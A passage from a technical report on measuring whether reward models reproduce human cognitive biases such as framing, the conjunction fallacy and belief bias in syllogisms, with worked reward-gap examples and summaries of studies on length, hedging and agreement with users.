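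The size of the framing effect also depended on the exact wording of the scenario. The researchers had Anthropic's language model Opus 5.5 write two paraphrases of each original scenario. When the tested models saw only the scenario, the framing effect differed between the three wordings by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Testing a reward model on a single wording could easily give a misleading result.

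### Why graded scores matter

Another part of the same study shows how counts of choices can hide an effect. In some conditions, the models could read a few information cards about the options before choosing. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference between gain and loss wording fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 points with four, counting all wordings together. But the effect on the odds barely changed. The researchers estimated that loss wording cut the odds of a safe choice by a factor of about 8 in both conditions.

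Both can be true because most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, which pushed the safe option's share close to 100% in both frames. Near 100%, even a large change in the odds barely changes the percentage. Reward gaps avoid this problem because they are log odds under the Bradley-Terry model.

Jev, the commercial decision model from the sunk-cost example, gives an even clearer case, though it is not a reward model in the usual sense. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) contrasts Jev's training with training on human preferences and says the aim is calibrated probabilities, so that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Judging other models' outputs is one of its advertised uses, and in *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) count reward models among the forerunners of such systems. But Jev's developer has not published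 its architecture, training data or training reward, so its results are useful here only for showing how to measure framing in a reward model.

Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev the original framing problem and an edited one, each with a certain option and a risky option of equal expected value. They collected 250 responses for each combination of version, frame and answer order. The probabilities below are approximate and are calculated from the confidence levels and changes the study reports.

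| Problem | Frame | Responses choosing certainty | Average probability of the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gain | 500 of 500 | 5% |
| Original | Loss | 485 of 500 | 39% |
| Edited | Gain | 500 of 500 | 31% |
| Edited | Loss | 500 of 500 | 21% |

Jev's choices hardly changed with the frame in the original problem and did not change at all in the edited one, but its probabilities shifted in both. The loss frame made the risky option about 34 points more probable in the original problem, which is the direction of the human effect, and about 11 points less probable in the edited one. On the scale of a reward gap, these shifts correspond to an $F$ of roughly 2.5 and −0.6.

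The experiment can't establish what caused the reversal. The researchers tested only one edited problem and ran it separately from the original, so they could not rule out a change in the service between runs. Answer order also changed the effect of the loss frame, which lowered the risky option's probability by 14 points when the certain option came first and by 7 when it came second.

One possible explanation is that Jev learned the human pattern for the disease problem alone, because that problem and its usual result appear in many publications. There is a similar hint in Chandramouli and Gernand's study. After GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had read cards, most of the framing effect that remained came from the outbreak scenario worded in deaths. The explicit mention of deaths could also explain that result, and neither study tested the two explanations against each other.

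According to Tang and Zheng, at most 1.33% of Jev's decisions changed when researchers asked the same 300 questions twice in an earlier test. Asking 250 times therefore measures Jev's answer to one prompt very precisely, but provides little evidence about framing problems in general. A reward model normally gives the same prompt and reply the same score every time, so repetition would add nothing. A researcher would need many scenarios and wordings instead.

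## The Linda problem: correct answer, tempting answer or familiar explanation

Decoy and framing problems need two versions because either choice can be reasonable on its own. The Linda problem has a correct answer, so a reward model can get it wrong on a single prompt.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Readers then decide which of two statements is more probable:

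(a) She works as a bank teller.
(b) She works as a bank teller and is an active feminist.

Most people choose (b), but it cannot be the more probable option. Write $T$ for "bank teller" and $F$ for "active feminist". Every bank teller either is an active feminist or is not, so

$$P(T) = P(T \text{ and } F) + P(T \text{ and not } F) \;\ge\; P(T \text{ and } F)$$

because a probability is never negative. The same proof works for any two events, and choosing the combination over one of its parts is known as the conjunction fallacy.

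### What people answer, and which argument convinces them

When Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates these two options, 85% chose (b). They argued that people judge probability by resemblance, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding feminism to the job improves the match. In a longer version, one group ranked eight statements about Linda by probability and another ranked them by how well she fitted each one. The two groups' average rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.98).

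On the longer list, doctoral students in decision science made the error about as often as undergraduates (85% against 89%). Training helped only when the comparison was easier to see. When 64 graduate students who had taken statistics courses rated the probability of each option on a scale, 36% rated (b) higher.

One follow-up experiment closely resembles the task that raters do for a reward model. The researchers showed 58 students two arguments and asked which was more convincing. The valid one was that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, while some bank tellers are not feminists. The invalid one was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Most of the students (65%) chose the invalid argument.

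If raters split that way on a pair of answers, the Bradley-Terry model would score the invalid argument about 0.6 points higher. If 85% of raters chose the bare answer (b), the model would score that answer about 1.7 points higher. These students were not paid raters, who might look the problem up, but their choices show how ordinary comparisons could train a reward model to favour the fallacy, even when both answers give reasons.

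### Whether the popular answer is a mistake

Some people may read (a) as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", in which case (b) could be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing (a) to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. The error became less common, but 57% of students still rated (b) higher.

They also gave the two statements to separate groups, so that neither statement could affect how people read the other. Some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the first group had no reason to read the question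 as "a suspension but no invasion".

The ambiguity of the word "probable" is a more serious difficulty. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people may take it to mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence", since the description of Linda would otherwise be irrelevant. They asked 18 students to explain the word to someone who didn't know it, and only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical.

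Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. Violations of the conjunction rule fell from 82–88% with the usual wording to 0% in one experiment and 13% in another. Tversky and Kahneman had seen a similar drop in a problem about heart attacks, from 65% with percentages to 25% with counts, and thought that counts made it easier to picture one group inside another. But when Hertwig and Gigerenzer described the same 200 women and asked about "probability", 67% of students still broke the rule, so the wording seems to matter a great deal. The researchers attributed about 30 percentage points of the drop to asking for numbers instead of a ranking.

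Bets can test the same judgment without using the word "probable". When students could choose which statement to bet $10 on, 56% chose (b), although (a) wins whenever (b) does. In a similar problem about rolling a die, played for real money, 65% chose a sequence that could appear only if a shorter sequence on the list appeared too. So ambiguity explains some of the errors but probably not all of them. Researchers disagree about how many it leaves unexplained. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) found significantly fewer errors with mild incentives, and far fewer when people could consult each other.

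A reward model that favours (b) might likewise have learned an everyday meaning of "probable". A researcher should also test versions that ask which statement is the better bet, and whether there are more bank tellers or more feminist bank tellers among 200 such women. A preference for (b) in those versions would be much harder to attribute to the meaning of "probable".

The forecasters' version needs a small change for a reward model, because raw scores from separate prompts have no common zero and can't be compared directly. One prompt can ask for the probability that Linda is a bank teller, and another for the probability that she is a feminist bank teller. The researcher scores replies such as "1%", "5%" and "20%" to each prompt and notes which scores highest. If "5%" scores highest for the single event and "20%" for the combination, the top-scoring answers violate the conjunction rule.

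### Six replies to the same question

The factory-parts example compared right and wrong conclusions in two manners, a short reason and a textbook-style explanation. Adding bare answers gives six replies:

| Manner | Right conclusion | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Option (a)." | "Option (b)." |
| Plain reasoning | "Option (a). Any feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but Linda could be a bank teller without being a feminist." | "Option (b). Linda sounds a lot like a feminist and not much like a bank teller." |
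| Textbook-style explanation | "This is the conjunction fallacy. People judge by how well a description fits a stereotype, but two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The answer is option (a)." | The same explanation, ending "The answer is option (b)." |

The plain replies are based on the two arguments that Tversky and Kahneman showed to students. All six replies answer the same prompt, so the researcher can compare their scores directly. Half the tests should list the options in the opposite order, in case the reward model favours a letter or a position.

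Suppose the scores, which are invented, come out like this:

| Manner | Right | Wrong | Gap, right minus wrong | Predicted share favouring the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Plain reasoning | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Textbook-style explanation | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 80% |

The preference for correctness is the average of the three gaps, which is 0.5. The preference for manner is the difference between row averages, each taken over the right and wrong replies. The textbook-style replies average 2.9 and the bare ones 1.2, a difference of 1.7, so manner matters more than three times as much as correctness here.

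The averages hide something, though. The reward model favours the tempting answer when the replies are bare and the correct one when they include an explanation. In statistics, this is an interaction: the effect of correctness depends on the manner. Its size is the difference between the first and last gaps:

$$I = 1.4 - (-0.4) = 1.8$$

If the gap were 0.5 in every row, the interaction $I$ would be zero, and the preferences for correctness and manner would add up. A negative interaction would be more worrying. For example, if the gap were 0.9 for bare answers and 0.1 for textbook-style ones, the textbook-style explanation would remove most of the penalty for the mistake. Later tests in this report measure how much reward models favour length, structure and confidence in general, but those measurements alone would not reveal an interaction.

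If the policy always explains itself, the gap between the bare answers matters least for tuning.

### Checking what causes the interaction

A positive interaction would not by itself show that the reward model understands the explanation. The wrong textbook-style reply states the rule and then contradicts it, so its low score could be a penalty for inconsistency rather than for the error about probability.

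A researcher can check this by adding a wrong reply that is consistent throughout. It could explain, in the same teaching style, that Linda's past is strong evidence of feminism, that good judges update on evidence, and that (b) is therefore more probable. If this reply scored close to 3.6, the reward model would be rewarding fluent teaching whether or not it was correct.

The opposite check pairs a correct conclusion with a bad reason, such as "Option (a), because philosophy graduates often work in banks." If this response scored as well as the valid argument, the reward model would probably be responding to the letter "(a)" and the presence of a reason. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a related fault, called "fallacy-oversight", in which a language model judging other models' answers ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at the final result.

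### Why Linda is a poor test by herself

The Linda problem is one of the most famous examples in psychology, and "Linda", "bank teller" and "conjunction fallacy" appear together in many texts. A reward model could therefore score all the correct replies highest by recognising the problem, without assessing probabilities.

*What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) describes an informal test in which the researchers renamed Linda "Marta", made her 33 and left the rest of the problem unchanged. ChatGPT answered correctly and explained the problem with what they call textbook accuracy. The researchers wondered whether it was reasoning or imitating people who already knew the answer. Changing the name and age could not settle this, because the rest of the description was still recognisable.

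A better item changes the content as well. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* uses newly written profiles, including one of Tomasz, who hikes every weekend and lists the birds he sees. A researcher could turn this profile into a choice by asking whether Tomasz is more likely to be a long-haul truck driver, or a long-haul truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. This question keeps the structure of the Linda problem without its familiar wording.

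Even so, a reward model might have learned to pick the shorter option whenever a question has this shape. A researcher can test for this by keeping Linda's description and changing "and" to "or", so that (b) reads "She works as a bank teller or is an active feminist, or both." This option includes every case in which Linda is a bank teller, so it is at least as probable as (a). Because the item no longer contains a conjunction of the two events, the usual explanation leads to the wrong answer.

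| Version | Correct answer | Answer that resemblance favours | Answer in the familiar explanation | Invented gap between textbook-style replies, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Linda | (a) | (b) | (a) | 1.4 |
| Linda renamed Marta | (a) | (b) | (a) | 1.3 |
| Tomasz | (a) | (b) | (a) | 0.2 |
| Linda with "or" | (b) | (b) | (a) | −1.1 |

In the last row, the right reply explains that "or" makes an option broader, and the wrong reply gives the familiar explanation of the conjunction fallacy. The human bias can't explain a preference for (a) here, because resemblance also favours (b). Gaps like these would suggest that the reward model responds to the bank-teller story by rewarding the explanation that usually accompanies it. A reward model that scored replies on their logic would have a positive gap in every row.

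The Tomasz result is harder to interpret because a small gap could mean either that the reward model had relied on recognition for Linda or that the birdwatching detail is more tempting than the feminist one. A researcher needs many new profiles, including some where the added detail is unrelated to the description. If the gap is large with an irrelevant detail and small with a fitting one, resemblance is probably affecting the scores.

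### What happens to language models when the details change

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made such changes systematically in *A Peek into Token Bias*. They built matched pairs of problems with the same logic and compared the models' answers within each pair. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

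In one test of 400 problems, an irrelevant detail replaced one that fitted the description. For example, Kai is a community leader who cares about preserving his cultural heritage. In the original version he works in law enforcement and joins a cultural preservation group, and in the altered version he learns the ukulele instead of joining the group. Models generally did better with the irrelevant detail, as one would expect if resemblance had misled them. They also did better when an ordinary name replaced a celebrity's.

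Another test put a solved example in the prompt before each new problem. All the models did worse when the person in the example was "Bob" instead of "Linda". This is evidence that the famous name helped, though the researchers changed it only in the example, not in the new problem. Prompts that named the fallacy or explained how to avoid it also improved the answers. A textbook-style reply gives a reward model a similar hint, which could make the model's gap larger than for bare answers.

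Jiang and colleagues analysed the pairs by ignoring those where a model was right both times or wrong both times. Write $n_{12}$ for the number of pairs where it solved only the original and $n_{21}$ for the number where it solved only the altered version. If the change made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal, and

$$z = \frac{n_{21} - n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_{21} + n_{12}}}$$

should usually lie between −2 and 2. If a reward model scored the right reply higher only in the original version of 30 pairs, and only in the altered version of 10, $z$ would be about −3.2. That would be good evidence that the alteration made the problems harder. The test counts only changes of sign, however, so a researcher should also report the average change in the reward gap.

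Replacing words with meaningless strings is another way to keep a description from swaying the answer. *Meaningless is better* (2024) did this with a modified Linda problem about a woman reading in a café, and found fewer errors. An earlier team had written that problem because models might have seen the original in training, and GPT-3.5 had failed to apply the conjunction rule to it.

Newer models still make the error, but less often. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* summarizes a 2026 report by Imannezhad and colleagues that GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

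### The closest result from an automated judge

No published study appears to have used a ready-made reward model to score replies to conjunction problems. The closest evidence comes from Jev, the commercial decision model from the framing tests, which can also be used as a judge.

Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev the original problem and an edited version about a different person, with an occupation and membership of an activist group. Jev chose the right answer in all 500 responses to the original and in none of the 500 to the edited version. The average probability of the right answer fell from about 90% to between 2% and 3%, equivalent to a reward gap falling from roughly 2.2 to −3.7.

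Such a large reversal suggests that Jev recognised the original, but the researchers note that it doesn't prove memorisation. They also wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of responses overall, but it didn't seem to be guessing. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. In two others, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the options changed places. The scenarios varied in language, grammar and how plausible the added event was, so it isn't clear which of these caused the errors.

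Jev was right every time on three adapted verbal puzzles from a test of intuitive errors, including one based on the trick question about overtaking the runner in second place. Unfamiliar wording is therefore too broad an explanation for its failure on conjunctions.

Horter and colleagues used a language model to judge whether preference labels showed a bias, then trained a reward model on mostly biased labels. They warn that such a judge may detect some biases reliably and miss others, such as conjunction errors. They therefore checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts where they were systematically backwards. A researcher who used a language model to mark the six replies would need a similar check, because a judge prone to the conjunction fallacy would mark the wrong replies as right.

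## Syllogisms: separating validity from believability

In the original Linda problem, the option that better fits Linda's description is the logically wrong one. Syllogisms let researchers vary an argument's validity and its conclusion's plausibility separately, so that the two agree in some problems and conflict in others.

A syllogism consists of two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion would have to be true whenever both premises were true, even if one of them is false in reality. It is believable if the conclusion agrees with what people already know. Belief bias means letting believability affect judgments of validity. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

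| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

If all mammals walked, whales would have to walk too, so the whale argument is valid. The rose argument has the same flaw as the mouse argument, because many things that need water aren't flowers. Its true conclusion makes the flaw easy to miss. In an experiment in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, only 4% of 50 untrained participants correctly rejected an almost identical argument about roses, while 94% accepted a valid argument with a believable conclusion.

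### How often people accept each kind of argument

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used the same words in arguments covering all four combinations of validity and believability. For example, if no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive, then some addictive things are not cigarettes. This argument is valid and its conclusion is believable. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout gives a valid argument that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. Swapping them only in the premises keeps the believable conclusion but makes the argument invalid.

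The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, validity made no difference when the conclusion was believable. Most students read the premises inside a short article, but a group in the second experiment that saw only the premises showed the same bias. In the third experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage, but the bias remained large.

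Raters who label answers for a reward model could make the same mistake. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) argues that researchers should expect belief bias from crowd workers, who usually earn more by working quickly. If 92% of raters preferred the reply "valid" to "invalid" for the invalid cigarette argument, the Bradley-Terry model would score "valid" about 2.4 points higher.

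### Four reward gaps

A researcher can test a reward model with a prompt that presents a syllogism and asks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The model scores two replies, "The argument is valid." and "The argument is invalid." The replies are short so that explanation style doesn't affect the comparison. The reward gap $G$ is the score of the "valid" reply minus the score of the "invalid" one, so it should be positive for valid arguments and negative for invalid ones.

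Here are some invented scores, which would in practice be averages over many arguments:

| Argument | "Valid" | "Invalid" | Gap | Predicted share favouring "valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable ($vb$) | 3.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 93% |
| Valid, unbelievable ($vu$) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Invalid, believable ($ib$) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Invalid, unbelievable ($iu$) | 0.7 | 1.7 | −1.0 | 27% |

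Sensitivity to validity is the average gap for valid arguments minus the average gap for invalid ones:

$$S_{\text{validity}} = \frac{G_{vb}+G_{vu}}{2} - \frac{G_{ib}+G_{iu}}{2} = 1.6 - 0.2 = 1.4$$

Sensitivity to believability compares the columns of the first table instead of its rows:

$$S_{\text{belief}} = \frac{G_{vb}+G_{ib}}{2} - \frac{G_{vu}+G_{iu}}{2} = 2.0 - (-0.2) = 2.2$$

The general leaning towards "valid" is the average of all four gaps:

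$$L = \frac{2.6+0.6+1.4-1.0}{4} = 0.9$$

This reward model responds to logic, but more to whether the conclusion is true in real life. It also favours the "valid" reply in general. A reward model that responded only to logic would have a large $S_{\text{validity}}$ and an $S_{\text{belief}}$ near zero.

For comparison, converting the students' answers in the first experiment to log odds gives about 1.1 for validity, 3.7 for believability and 0.6 for the leaning. A reward model that predicted those answers exactly would have the same values.

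Evans and colleagues also found that validity affected acceptance more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) warn against treating such a difference in raw percentages as a difference in reasoning ability. They reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability did not generally change how well people could tell valid arguments from invalid ones. They recommend analysing acceptance on a scale such as log odds, which reward gaps are already on. In the invented example, the difference is small: validity adds 1.2 to the gap for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones.

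A third set of arguments, with made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons", would show how the reward model scores the replies when the conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used such arguments and found that both people and language models leaned slightly towards "valid". Comparing the reward model's gaps on these arguments with its gaps on the others would also show whether believable conclusions raise the gap, unbelievable ones lower it, or both.

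A reward model might lean this way simply because it gives the word "valid" a higher score, whatever the argument, much as some of the models that Christian and colleagues tested gave higher scores to common words. A researcher could check by scoring the replies "Yes" and "No" to two questions. "Yes" means valid in reply to "Does the conclusion follow?", but "No" means valid in reply to "Could the premises be true and the conclusion false?" A reward model that merely scored "Yes" higher would lean towards valid on the first question and invalid on the second.

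The form of the argument also matters. Ando, Morishita and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO*, describe a separate error in which people read "All A are B" as if it also meant "All B are A". The rose argument would be valid if everything that needs water were a flower. The mouse argument can be misread in the same way, so the error should largely cancel out of $S_{\text{belief}}$, but it would still lower $S_{\text{validity}}$. The cigarette arguments avoid this error because their premises mean the same thing when reversed. For example, if no cigarettes are inexpensive, then no inexpensive things are cigarettes.

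The test needs all four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable conclusions. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a large Japanese benchmark, tests models on logically valid conclusions that conflict with people's beliefs. It could supply items for one of the four combinations, but a reward model that always favoured "valid" would get every such item right.

### Why a difference in accuracy can mislead

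Poddar and colleagues instead measure belief bias as accuracy on congruent arguments minus accuracy on incongruent ones. They call an argument congruent if logic and belief lead to the same answer, as with the robins and the mice, and incongruent if they conflict, as with the whales and the roses.

This is easy to understand, but it depends on the general leaning. In the next table, only the leaning changes, while the invented reward model's sensitivity to validity and believability stays the same. The higher-scoring reply counts as the model's answer.

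| Leaning towards "valid" | Congruent gaps ($vb$, $iu$) | Incongruent gaps ($vu$, $ib$) | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7, −1.9 (both right) | −0.3, 0.5 (both wrong) | 100 points |
| 0.9 | 2.6, −1.0 (both right) | 0.6, 1.4 (one right) | 50 points |
| 2.5 | 4.2, 0.6 (one right) | 2.2, 3.0 (one right) | 0 points |

With a strong enough leaning, the reward model calls everything valid and the measured bias disappears, although believability still moves the gap by 2.2.

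Poddar and colleagues tested 14 language models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 originals and made three variants of each by substituting nonsense words, reversing the order of the premises, or doing both. Twelve models did better on congruent arguments, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points. The best four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B, had differences below 2 points, but they were at least 99% accurate overall, which left almost no room for a difference.

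The four cells also had very unequal sizes. The study's published totals imply 18 valid-believable arguments, 58 valid-unbelievable, 20 invalid-believable and 64 invalid-unbelievable, with the nonsense arguments counted as unbelievable. A model that rejected every argument would be right on 64 of the 82 congruent arguments and 20 of the 78 incongruent ones. It would appear to have a belief bias of 52 percentage points even though it ignored believability.

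Several of the models did lean strongly one way. The next table gives the reported differences for five of them and acceptance rates calculated from the study's precision and recall figures. The last column shows the difference each model would have if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at those rates regardless of believability.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Reported difference | Difference with no belief effect |
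|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 16% | 2% | +47 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 47% | 9% | +32 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | Under 1% | +28 | +30 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 89% | 29% | −8 | −10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −14 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the largest reported bias, but its tendency to reject arguments accounts for nearly all of it. Gemma 3 27B has the most negative score, yet that score is 11 points further in the human direction than its acceptance rates would predict. The remaining differences could reflect how hard the arguments in each cell were, so they are only rough signs of belief bias. Averaging the reward gaps within each cell first, as in the four-cell test, gives every cell equal weight.

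### What the belief scores in *Instructed to Bias* measure

*Instructed to Bias* includes belief scores for the same pretrained and tuned models as its decoy test:

| Model | Belief score, valid arguments | Belief score, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
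| Mistral | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Text-davinci-003's score of 0.65 on invalid arguments is a difference between two accuracies, not the share of believable but invalid arguments it accepted. The study defines this score as accuracy when the conclusion is unbelievable minus accuracy when the argument uses nonsense words. For example, a model that correctly rejected 95% of the unbelievable arguments and 30% of the nonsense ones would score 0.65, and belief would have helped it reach the right answer. The score for valid arguments works the same way, comparing believable conclusions with nonsense ones.

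By this definition, a score of 0.65 also means that text-davinci-003 accepted at least 65% of the invalid nonsense arguments, because accuracy on the unbelievable ones can't exceed 100%. That would be a strong tendency to answer "valid". However, the study's example of belief bias is a believable but invalid argument about diamonds, and part of its discussion describes the score as acceptance of such arguments minus acceptance of nonsense ones. If so, the model accepted at most 35% of the invalid nonsense arguments. Under either definition, the score is a difference from a neutral baseline, so we can't use it to determine the error rate on arguments like the one about roses.

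The study also found that the GPT-3 models became more accurate as their belief scores rose. As with the certainty scores, part of the rise in belief scores may come from models starting to respond to the content at all. GPT-4 judged 84% of the arguments correctly but still scored 0.49 on the invalid ones.

Lampinen and colleagues provide more direct evidence of the human error in language models, because they report how often each model answered "valid" for each combination of validity and believability. The models they tested, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, usually accepted arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid. Validity affected the models' answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable, as it had for the students in 1983. These are old models, though, and none of them is a reward model.

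### Reward models that check reasoning steps

No published study appears to have tested reward models on all four kinds of syllogism. The closest evidence concerns process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Developers use them mainly for mathematics, where a wrong step can look plausible.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of wrong ones. In log odds, that is a sensitivity to correctness of about 2.2 and a leaning towards acceptance of about 1.9. GenPRM-7B leaned towards rejection. It accepted 52% of correct steps and rejected 74% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.1 and a leaning of −0.5.

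The researchers attribute the usual leaning toward accepting steps partly to training data. In the common dataset PRM800K, 73% of steps are correct, although only 14% of complete solutions are, and developers typically train on each step's label separately. When the researchers instead trained on pairs of correct and incorrect steps and added harder examples, the share of wrong steps accepted fell from 69% to 47%. Ordinary reward models already learn from pairs, so this cause may affect them less.

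A reward model that accepts wrong answers limits what a developer can gain from best-of-n sampling, in which the developer draws n answers from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose half the answers are right, and a simple accept-or-reject model accepts all of those and 69% of the wrong ones. The chosen answer will then be right only about 59% of the time by the researchers' formula, however many answers the developer draws.

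*Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two process reward models reliably ignored changes of style but detected faulty logic inconsistently. These results don't show whether the models confuse believability with validity, since a wrong step can earn a high score for many reasons besides a believable conclusion.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, come closer to syllogisms. They generated chains of formal reasoning, inserted an error into one step and recalculated the later steps to keep the argument coherent. A symbolic prover, a program that checks what follows from a set of statements, helped confirm that the altered step did not follow from the earlier ones. They then trained process reward models on the correct and faulty chains and used them to choose among eight answers to each problem from seven reasoning benchmarks. Compared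 with using the original reward models, this raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B.

Chi and Wang did not vary believability, but researchers could adapt their method to do so. The faulty chains begin as formal symbols, so researchers could fill the same chain with words that make its conclusion believable, unbelievable or meaningless, and check whether the reward gap changes.

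## Do reward models prefer answers that sound well reasoned?

The syllogism test used replies of only a few words to keep style from affecting the scores. A textbook-style explanation of the Linda problem is longer than a bare answer, usually sounds more certain, and often has more structure. Researchers have measured how reward models respond to these features on ordinary questions. They didn't score replies that name a bias, but their results show what else could raise or lower such a reply's score.

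### Length, hedging and answer order

*One Bias After Another* reports the broadest measurements. The researchers tested three reward models from Skywork, one from AllenAI and an older one that OpenAssistant released in 2023. One of the Skywork models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The questions came from four collections covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics.

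| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one | The same, with a long correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
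| Skywork Llama 8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |

For the length test, a small language model solved each school mathematics problem 100 times. For each problem, the researchers kept one correct and one wrong solution, both averaging under 200 words, and had the same model expand the correct one to about 480 words. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not it had been expanded.

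OpenAssistant's model did no better than chance with the normal solutions but got 84% right with the long ones, so it was probably favouring the longer text. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was long. The researchers think developers overcorrected for the old preference for length.

That may be part of the reason, but a small model told to pad a solution may also add repetition or mistakes, which a reward model could reasonably penalise. When the researchers scored 64 ordinary solutions to each problem, the newer models' scores were almost uncorrelated with length (−0.02 to 0.03). The penalty may therefore apply to padding more than to long answers in general.

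The hedging test compared two versions of each answer, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI's model on one set of general-knowledge questions.

The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was stated directly. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork Llama 8B scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged correct one nearly three-quarters of the time. A hedge makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but a reward model should still score it above a wrong one.

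The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On a set of academic questions, Skywork Llama 8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer in 99.7% of the questions where it had ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of those where it had ranked them wrongly.

The order of the options affected scores too. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, OpenAssistant's model was more accurate if the correct one came last, and the newer models generally did better if it came first. For Skywork Llama 8B, the difference was 24 points on mathematics but less than 2 on the academic questions. A researcher therefore can't assume that order has the same effect on different types of problem.

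### Agreement with the user and familiar writing

To test whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, the researchers added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 12" to the user's question. They counted only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, to rule out uncertainty as the reason for following a wrong one. The reward models followed wrong suggestions 24% to 63% of the time. OpenAssistant's model chose the suggested answer about as often when it was wrong (63%) as when it was right (60%).

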